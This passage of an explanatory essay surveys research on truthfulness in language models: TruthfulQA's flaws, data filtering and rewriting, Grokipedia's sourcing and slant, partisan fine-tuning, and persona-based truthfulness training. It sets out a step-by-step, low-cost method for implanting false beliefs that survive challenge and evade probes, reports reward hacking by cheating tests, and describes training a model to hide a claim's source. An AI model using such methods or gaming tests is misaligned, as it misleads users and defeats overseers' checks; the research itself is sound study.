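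The benchmark counts an answer as true only if it is literally true of the real world, with the kind of support a scientific article or Wikipedia would require, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. The researchers wrote the reference answers themselves. One outsider checked 100 of them and disagreed with 7. Another outsider answered questions from the benchmark, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. They thought these disagreements hardly mattered in 2021, when models scored far below people. The disagreements matter more now, because a difference of a few points between two top models could come entirely from disputed labels.

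The multiple-choice version, which is cheaper to run, had a worse problem, because several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another and a model could find the right one by picking the odd one out. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models ranked much the same on both versions, so they had probably not been exploiting the flaw.

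The new version of the test has a flaw too. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time without reading the question, using only six features of an answer's style, such as its length and how much it hedges. The most useful clue is an opening negation, which appears in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. Because the test is about misconceptions, the true answer is often a denial, so a model that had learned only to sound skeptical would do well on it.

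Nearly all of TruthfulQA's questions have settled answers, which limits its use for contested empirical questions more than any of these flaws does. A model can learn that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis and still be very bad at answering questions about the minimum wage.

### Filtering, weighting and labelling

If the training text teaches errors, a developer can change it. The simplest method is filtering, in which a program scores each document and those with low scores are discarded. DeepMind filtered the text for its Gopher model more heavily than usual, favoring high-quality and scientific sources. Lin and colleagues reported in an appendix that Gopher was among the newer models that beat the original GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. This is weak evidence for filtering, because Gopher was also larger and differed in other ways.

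Filtering takes little compute, but a filter for "quality" may not measure accuracy. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which selected pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web links. When they ran it on American high school newspapers, it gave higher scores to papers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban areas. Its scores also did not match the factual reliability of news sources. Filtering can also remove knowledge a truthful model needs. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on text with less toxic language produced less of it but were worse at recognizing it. The same could well happen with misinformation, since a model that was never trained on the arguments for a false claim is less able to answer someone who believes it.

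Weighting is gentler because the developer keeps the doubtful text but shows the model the trusted text more often. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, Wikipedia made up well under 1% of the available text but 3% of the text used in training. The model saw Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but saw less than half of the general web crawl. Weighting is limited because trusted text is scarce and a model gains less from each repetition. It also repeats the trusted source's mistakes, such as the World Health Organization's early claim that COVID-19 was not airborne.

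A third method keeps all the training text and labels it by source. In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each document's web address in front of its text for most of pretraining. Their model reached the usual performance with a third less data, and they could then steer it by adding an address to the prompt. Adding "wikipedia.org", for example, reduced the amount of harmful text it produced. Labels preserve information about who disagrees with whom, which a model would need to weigh evidence. The model learns what each site tends to publish, but somebody still has to choose which site it should sound like. A label for a whole site is also crude, because good and bad newspapers alike print a mix of accurate and inaccurate claims.

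All of these methods require choosing a standard of truth. On the minimum wage, anyone filtering out "unreliable" economics would have to choose between the work of Card and Krueger and that of Neumark and Wascher, though all four published in reputable places.

### Musk's plan to rewrite everything

The most ambitious option is to have a model rewrite the training text. On 21 June 2025 Musk announced on X that xAI would use the next version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data learn too much garbage, which is a fair description of imitative falsehoods.

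Training text can be rewritten in a limited way. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model paraphrase web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's, then trained new models on the paraphrases and the originals together. This made pretraining about three times faster. But they aimed to improve the pages' wording without changing the claims, whereas Musk wants to change the claims.

Rewriting the training text would take a lot of computation, but not an unreasonable amount. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment, and running a finished model takes about two. A rewriting model has to read each document and write a new one of similar length, so it needs about four operations per parameter for each fragment of the original. Rewriting a corpus once would take roughly two-thirds as much computation as training a model of the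 same size on it. Checking each claim with searches or long reasoning would take many times more.

The harder problem is that Grok can delete only the errors it recognizes, and what it recognizes as an error depends on its earlier training on the same uncorrected text and on whatever xAI taught it afterwards. It will therefore keep any errors it shares with its sources, and where it is wrong and a source is right, it will replace a true statement with a false one.

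Suppose that the original documents are right 80% of the time on a thousand disputed claims, and that Grok is right on 90% of the claims. Rewriting the documents with Grok then raises their average accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the true version of the 100 claims that Grok gets wrong disappears from every document. A model trained on the original text could at least have learned that writers disagreed about those claims, whereas the rewritten text unanimously supports 100 falsehoods and gives a model no reason to doubt them. Condorcet's argument for majorities fails here because it requires independent judgments, and a million documents corrected by one model largely share that model's errors.

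A model rewriting its training text can correct some mistakes that it would otherwise repeat, by running a program to check arithmetic or comparing a date with an official register. The developer could also tell it to record disagreements instead of resolving them. Keeping the originals in the training mix would preserve the dissent, but also the garbage that Musk wanted to remove. Outside checks are scarcest on contested empirical questions, where Musk most wants the text corrected.

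### Grokipedia as a test of the plan

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". A few days later he said the team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and make changes. Grokipedia is a small-scale version of the rewriting plan, without the retraining, and outsiders can compare each article with the Wikipedia original.

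For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were close to the originals. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996". But Grok had changed articles on disputed subjects much more. Among about 2,000 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles.

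The new articles were much longer and had about twice as many citations, but their sources were worse on average. Triedman and Mantzarlis graded the sources using a list of Wikipedia editors' verdicts on frequently debated sources.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

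Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These counts made headlines, but they are tiny beside the total number of citations, so the shares in the table are better evidence. Even so, the last row partly reflects length, since an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. Grading Grokipedia by the rules of Wikipedia's editors is also a little unfair, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia. However, a separate set of ratings, combined from several expert sources, also favored Wikipedia. On the other hand, 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with 2 of Wikipedia's.

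The researchers also found this circularity in Grokipedia's sources, which included 1,050 links to X users' shared conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked Grok to dig up dirt on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok did so, adding that some of the material was solid and some speculative. A claim from that reply then appeared near the top of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the conversation cited as its source.

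Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many Grokipedia articles were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that the sourcing was error-prone where they differed. In an otherwise copied article on the singer Feist, Grok had added that her father died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, found that her own entry falsely claimed her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. She explains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grok took the claim from an activist's fabrication. She also complains that Grokipedia leaves it unclear whether vaccines cause autism. If she is right, Grok has presented a settled question as open, which is a worse failure for a truth-seeking encyclopedia than a political tilt.

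### Does Grokipedia lean to the right?

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the study in 2026. Grokipedia's articles fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and one sharply different. In the second group, the news sources Grok cited were further to the right than Wikipedia's, especially on politics, history and religion, though they still leaned left overall. The researchers suspect that xAI did this deliberately, but they cannot check because xAI has not published Grok's instructions. They rated the outlets and not the articles, so the shift does not show that anything Grok wrote was false. It could be an improvement if Wikipedia had relied too heavily on left-leaning outlets.

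*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles, one from each encyclopedia, about people who had served in governments around the world. Four AI models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favor. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral, and overall they rated 39% of its articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's were somewhat more favorable to socially liberal politicians. A party's ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

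Grok rated its own encyclopedia, Grokipedia, as slightly more biased than Wikipedia. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 is strongly biased, Grok gave Grokipedia an average of 0.42 and Wikipedia 0.38, while Claude gave them 0.95 and 0.71. Vlahos and colleagues argue from Grok's ratings that the patterns are in the articles and not in the judges. This goes too far, since all four models learned from overlapping text and could share a bias. The judges also hardly agreed on what neutrality is, as Claude called 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. Nobody has compared their ratings with people's. The definition of neutrality in the prompt came from Wikipedia's policy, although removing it changed few ratings in a small check.

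*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians, living and dead, to find out what kind of tilt Grokipedia has. For every sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's "lean" is the average difference between the two. In February 2026, Grokipedia's lean was to the right of Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats, and the average lean of Democrats' biographies was the same in both encyclopedias.

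Ideology seems to be a better explanation than party. Koch and Posztos had scores for 1,022 of the politicians, based on votes in Congress and running from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. Lean rose with this score in both encyclopedias, but 2.08 times as steeply in Grokipedia. They conclude that Grok moves liberals further left and conservatives further right rather than favoring a party, perhaps because it writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

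Their own numbers show that the stretching is lopsided. The fitted shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

where a positive shift is to the right. For a conservative at 0.5 this gives 0.18 to the right, and for an equally liberal politician at −0.5 it gives only 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move right as well. "Stretches" is accurate, but so is "moves right on average".

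Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grok favors Musk's political allies. Musk's political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans. Their biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it hadn't spent money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test could have missed an extra shift of up to about 0.07, half the shift for other Republicans. The test also can't show whether Musk's opinions shaped the encyclopedia as a whole.

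The most serious limit of the study is that a classifier cannot tell taking a side from describing one. In Koch and Posztos's own example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion after a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives jumps from almost zero to almost one. "Pro-life" is the movement's own word, so the phrase may well reveal some sympathy. But it is also true of DeWine, and a reader might want to know it. If Grok simply writes more about what politicians believe, conservatives' biographies will sound more conservative and liberals' more liberal without any favoritism. The ratio stayed near two among articles of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the result. People would have to read the sentences to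 settle how much of the rest is slant.

All three studies measure sources, tone or balance, and none checks a large sample of Grokipedia's claims against the evidence. They make it hard to believe that rewriting removed bias, as Musk had promised it would. No one yet knows whether the rewriting made the text more or less accurate overall.

### When the corrections stopped

An encyclopedia that starts with a poor draft can still turn out well if somebody corrects it. Grokipedia's readers cannot edit articles, but they can suggest changes for Grok to accept or reject. At first, Grok typically decided within minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found almost no decisions after 25 April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add the undisputed fact that SpaceX had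 sold shares to the public in June. Grok had also stopped making its own edits.

The public record of past corrections was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared in the log as rejected, though some of those changes were still in the articles. Updates resumed in September, but for about five months before that, a false claim in somebody's biography stayed there whatever evidence they sent.

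DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. Developers who collect new training text from the web will pick up both Grokipedia's articles and the answers based on them, so Grok's corrections can reach other companies' models even if xAI never carries out Musk's plan.

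## Fine-tuning a model to state a chosen view

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than changing the pretraining text. Even a single researcher can use it to move a chatbot's politics.

### Rozado's political models

In February 2023, the same month that Musk tweeted about TruthGPT, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, made a model that he half-jokingly named RightWingGPT. He wanted its biases to be the opposite of ChatGPT's. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his list of the views the model should favor, including the traditional family, Christian morality and low taxes.

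Rozado began with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests and 489 longer answers on political topics, according to his post, reproduced in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. He then had another GPT model rephrase these until he had 5,282 examples. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, he put the computing cost at $300. The finished model consistently gave right-leaning answers. But because some of its training examples came from political tests, its scores on those tests could partly reflect memorized answers.

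Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5. He first gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and on most tests they came out left of center. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views from −10 (left, libertarian) to 10 (right, authoritarian), they averaged −3.69 and −4.19. He then made three new models:

- LeftWingGPT learned from about 34,000 snippets of text, from sources such as *The New Yorker* and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.
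- RightWingGPT learned from about 32,000, from sources such as *National Review* and the economist Thomas Sowell.
- DepolarizingGPT learned from about 14,000 longer ones, mainly from a think tank that tries to integrate left and right.

GPT-3.5 also wrote some answers for each set, slanted to match. Training the left and right models cost about $2,000 in total, according to the press article excerpted in *How Chatbots became Political*.

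All three models ended up roughly where Rozado had aimed them. The left and right models moved in opposite directions on every test he plotted, and the third landed nearer the center. He charts these shifts but does not state their size in the text. The effect also extended beyond questionnaires. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he asked the models for policy recommendations in their own words, and the left and right models mostly gave ones that matched their intended side.

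Researchers at Brown University showed a model a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to the same question and trained it toward one and away from the other (Brown University, *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, 2024).

### Partisan text and judgments of fact

A political leaning can also affect how a model judges facts. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) showed this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They continued pretraining separate copies of the model on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, rather than giving it example answers.

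The copy trained on left-leaning Reddit posts moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale of the Political Compass. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes. Rozado's method seems to have worked better, perhaps because his examples included direct answers to political questions.

Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan copies to detect misinformation, all on the same statements with the same labels from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The left-leaning copies were stricter with falsehoods from right-leaning media and more lenient with falsehoods from left-leaning media. The right-leaning copies did the opposite. For example, Donald Trump said in 2016 that crime was reaching record levels, and Bernie Sanders said that people in Flint paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water.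 Both claims are labeled false in the dataset, and the original RoBERTa also classified them as false. Both right-leaning copies classified Trump's claim as true, and both left-leaning copies classified Sanders's claim as true.

This double standard barely showed in average accuracy, which was 88.8% for the original model and between 86.0% and 88.6% for the four partisan copies. A developer who looked only at the average might have concluded that the partisan text had done little harm.

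The partisan models combined scored 90.9%, higher than any single one. This fits Condorcet's argument that judges with different errors can correct one another. But combining models often raises accuracy whatever their politics, so the result is only weak evidence that the political disagreement helped.

### Fewer examples and a newer model

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and needed far fewer examples. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude answer them from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, and they named no parties or politicians. For another experiment they wrote 100 questions about music, with one set of answers that preferred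 country and another that preferred pop, indie and hip-hop.

They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and gave all the copies the Political Compass test.

| Training examples | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 |
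| Country music | +3.38 | +6.10 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | −9.63 | −8.82 |

Training on the balanced economics answers moved the model slightly further right than training on the right-leaning ones did, so the table does not show that right-leaning content caused the first shift. Similarly, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often significantly changed the scores of four families of smaller open models, whatever the content of the training examples.

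A second test suggests that the content did matter for GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues compared the models' answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The original model's answers were closer to the Democrats' by 0.047, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. Fine-tuning on balanced economics reduced this gap only to 0.034, while right-leaning economics reduced it to 0.008 and left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072.

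The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens on a German voting-advice questionnaire. After training on a hundred conversations about country music and similar tastes, it agreed most with the AfD, the furthest-right party in parliament, and its agreement with that party rose from 24% to 89%. The researchers think the model partly infers what kind of person would give the answers in its training conversations, then adopts that persona when answering other questions.

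Some of the spread looks more like word association than ideology. The models with right-leaning economics training also became more likely to choose turning right at a fork in the road or stirring clockwise. They chose the "right-hand" option in about 54% of such questions, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for the left-leaning models.

A developer who installs a view this way can therefore also get other views that nobody chose. When asked about the writer Charles Murray, one of the economics models claimed that genes explain 70–80% of the gap in IQ scores between black and white people. The original model had dismissed this idea, and none of the economics answers mentioned it.

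How far such effects spread seems to vary. In Google's smaller Gemma 3, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 in GPT-4.1. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes an experiment with liberal and conservative conversations in which the shift shrank as the questions got further from the training topics.

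### How to install a belief

A model that gives conservative answers could be stating views it doesn't believe. To find out, researchers need a claim with many consequences, so that they can check whether the model also acts on those consequences.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, count a claim as more deeply believed the more it behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which other researchers at Anthropic had described earlier that year. One of their false claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has five steps:

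1. Write a few paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model write about 40,000 varied documents set in that world. It first lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. This costs about $16 to $80 per claim, depending on the model that does the writing.
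3. Add an equal number of ordinary web pages, and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train a finished chatbot to predict this text, as in pretraining.
5. Question the chatbot about the claim and its consequences.

The documents mostly take the claim for granted instead of arguing for it. For example, a recipe gives the temperature, and a bakery's safety manual allows for it. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of a single description instead of such varied documents, it repeated the claim about as well when asked directly but was much worse at using it elsewhere. Training a model to state a claim is thus easier than training it to reason from the claim.

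### Which false claims held

The researchers installed 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They first tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

Next they challenged the model. They told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. They had a second model argue against it for four turns.

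Finally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. In a stricter test, they installed 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama and trained probes specifically to find the false ones.

| Kind of false claim | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held under challenge. The stricter probes could not detect any of these. |
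| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held under challenge. The stricter probes missed three of five. |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under challenge, but the stricter probes detected it. |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and probes detected it. |

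The first row is weaker evidence than the middle rows, because the original model already treated many of those claims as plausible. In the middle rows, the documents contradicted what the model had already learned. The gravity model shows that a belief can be partial. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Putting the claim in the system prompt gave weaker results. The model used the claim in its work but often dropped it when challenged, whereas the document-trained models usually kept theirs and often produced counterarguments using details from the invented world. Longer reasoning had little effect. Another model, Qwen3-32B, changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

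The researchers put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the obvious errors but made little or no difference to its belief in the more plausible claims, even though the model could easily recognize the documents as false when asked. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants a truth-seeking model. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions or to nobody at all also made no clear difference.

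When the researchers trained the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true, it did not believe the claim once they removed the instruction. They suspect that this training changed a role the model could play and left its normal answers alone. Whether a model comes to believe a claim it is trained on can therefore depend on how the developer presents the claim.

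### Passing the tests without the belief

Even a model that passes all these tests might not hold the belief in every sense that matters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an installed belief is as hard as checking any other belief a model has, and that the model could still be role-playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs.

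In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case where those tendencies did not occur together. They studied "reward hacking", in which a model cheats to earn a reward, for example by making a program quit before its tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model in its training prompts that such cheating is acceptable can prevent this, apparently because cheating then no longer suggests bad character.

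The researchers tried to get the same protection from 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and defended it in debate. But when they then trained it to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, with misbehavior scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The method failed to remove the model's old association with cheating, but it could add a new one, since documents that linked cheating to unrelated ethical views carried over into later behavior as intended.

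This result comes from one model and one set of documents, and it concerns a judgment of conduct more than a fact. It still matters for contested questions, because a model usually already has associations with them.

Developers can also make belief harder to measure by training a model to appear to believe a claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt for each document. With 10,000 training facts, the model treated new facts in its prompt as its own knowledge in 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. When challenged, it still abandoned a fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone. The researchers then rewarded it for not naming the prompt as its source, which raised its scores. They warn that this also makes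 the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to hide where the claim came from.

### The same method installs opposite answers

Rozado used the same method to fine-tune three models to express left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist views, and it worked for all three. Where the three disagree about a fact, at most one of them can be right. His success is therefore not evidence of which one is right, and there is no particular reason to think it is the centrist model.

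There is a little evidence that training a model to state a false view damages it more broadly, which could help reveal that the view is false. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety. The model then endorsed a user's decision to skip insulin, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by 16 percentage points. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on documents that assert a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones. But its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed. Documents about a surprising truth might have the same side effect.

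A model's resistance to a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false. The obvious errors were hard to train into the model because it had given them a low probability beforehand, and Slocum and colleagues could predict much of the method's success from the probability it had given each claim. A model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would presumably have resisted the true claim that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers.

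Holding a belief through every challenge is useful only when the belief is right, and it can be a sign that a model isn't seeking the truth. A truth-seeking model would give up a false claim when the arguments went against it, but the models trained on synthetic documents usually kept their false claims through four rounds of counterarguments.

A developer could train one model on 40,000 documents in which a $15 minimum wage eliminates 1.3 million jobs, and another on 40,000 in which it eliminates none. Both claims are plausible enough that the method would probably work for either, and writing each set of documents would cost less than $100. Each model could then generate debate arguments for its figure and use it in a budget forecast. To find out which figure was closer to the truth, the developer would have to go back to the studies of minimum wages' effects.

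## Fine-tuning a model to be truthful in general

A developer who trains a model on one view at a time has to find the right answer to every question first. It would be far more useful to train the model on a few hundred settled questions and have it learn to answer the rest truthfully too. The best evidence that this can work comes from Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model on true answers about some popular misconceptions, and it then gave more true answers about unrelated ones.

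### Why truthfulness might carry over

A model might be trained on whether blood type affects personality and tested on whether a single day's weather reflects the climate. Knowing the answer to the first question doesn't help with the second, so if the training improves performance on the second, the improvement must come from something other than the facts the model was taught.

Joshi and colleagues think it is a persona. Some people and outlets on the internet are reliable about many subjects, and they tend to share other features, such as a formal tone and agreement on certain basic facts. A model that has to predict everyone's writing does better if it groups similar writers, because it can then guess what one of them would say about a new subject. In the researchers' example, the BBC and *The New York Times* fall into a truthful group and InfoWars into an untruthful one.

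Under the persona hypothesis, a language model groups the writers who might have produced a passage into a few personas, then averages over them. The wording of a question provides clues about the persona. Anyone might ask "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?", but "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" mostly appears in text by people who think it is deadly. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning on true answers raises the probability of the truthful persona for every question at once, without having to change what any persona would say.

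To look for such a persona, the researchers used Alpaca, an early chatbot that a Stanford team made by training Meta's first Llama model on the instruction collection of the same name. They trained probes to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be true, using only the model's internal activity before it had written any of the answer. The best probes scored about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was clearly better than chance, so the answer's truth was partly determined before Alpaca began writing it. But the researchers think the probes were probably picking up the question's style or a false assumption in it. Either would help with the prediction without being a concept of truth.

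### A test with invented arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues wanted to control who wrote a model's training data, which is impossible with text from the internet, so they trained a small network from scratch on equations. Each equation had a letter in front to show who had "written" it. Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to be the true one. Truthful writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful ones at most 20%. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful writer would usually combine 3 and 2 to get 5, while an untruthful one would usually get 1.

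The experiment had seven speakers and four operators. Speakers A, B and C used all four. Speakers D to G appeared only with the first three, and ranged from D, who was wrong about all three, to G, who was right about all three. The researchers then tested what the network predicted when G used the fourth operator.

In one version of the training text, A and B were truthful about everything and C was truthful about nothing. The network then predicted that G would be right about the fourth operator and that D would be wrong. In the other version, A, B and C were each right about only two operators, and mostly not the same two. The network then predicted that G would be wrong about the fourth operator. The speaker most like G in this version was A, who was right about the first two operators and wrong about the fourth.

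Both versions contained plenty of true equations for every operator. But the second had no group of speakers who were right about everything, so the network had no truthful persona to assign G to.

The researchers also tested whether the network computes only the answer it gives. They trained one set of probes to find the true answer in its internal activity and another to find the false one. Depending on the speaker, the probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%. Similar probes for the answer to an unrelated operation recovered it in at most 48% of cases. The network apparently computed both answers, then gave the one that fit the speaker. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness only has to change which answer they give, which would explain how a few hundred examples could have a broad effect.

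The experiment is clever, but its miniature world is much simpler than the internet. Each equation includes its speaker's name, the true answers are no harder to compute than the false ones, and the truthful speakers agree on nearly everything. The researchers acknowledge all three simplifications. Agreement among truthful speakers is the least likely of the three to hold on contested questions.

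### What the training did to Alpaca

For the main experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of TruthfulQA's questions and tested it on the other 164. They also trained a copy on false answers. To check whether practice at answering questions would help by itself, they trained two more copies on the same number of ordinary question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

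The researchers and an automatic judge marked the answers. They then marked answers to 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions, after removing any questions that resembled those in TruthfulQA.

| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
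| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

On TruthfulQA the gain is large by either measure. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain it, since both kinds of ordinary training lowered the human scores. The gain also doesn't seem to depend on seeing similar subjects in training. The model improved nearly as much on whole categories left out of its training, such as all the questions on law, health, economics and other specialized fields. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four-fifths. Putting 20 example answers in the prompt, without any training, also raised the score substantially, though 10 were too few.

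The human scores deserve more weight than the automatic ones. The automatic judge was a model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA's answers. It passed 7 percentage points more of Alpaca's answers than the human judges did before Alpaca was fine-tuned to be truthful, and 16 points more afterward. It may have passed some of the extra answers because they sounded like TruthfulQA's true answers. However, the human judges were the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis.

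The last column matters most to anyone who wants a generally truthful model, and its results are much less encouraging. True answers raised the score on the other misconceptions by only 5 points, and each score has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the real effect could be zero. False answers lowered the score by 23 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

The result may be lopsided partly because a model can give a false answer to almost any question without having learned the true one. Alpaca was a small model, and if it had never learned the truth about some of the 83 misconceptions, no persona could have supplied it.

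### Learning to sound like a debunker

Joshi and colleagues give another possible reason in a footnote. Many of TruthfulQA's questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to deny anything that sounds like a popular belief. The classifier that picked true answers without reading the questions relied most on whether an answer opened with a denial.

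Testing the model on categories left out of fine-tuning doesn't rule out the possibility that it learned only a habit of denial. TruthfulQA's questions about nutrition, law and conspiracy theories differ in subject, but nearly all of them prompt the model to repeat a mistake. The small number of examples needed doesn't rule it out either, because a model can learn a habit of denial from as few examples as it needs to change persona. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown only that *some* shared features distinguish truthful speakers, and that these features could be superficial.

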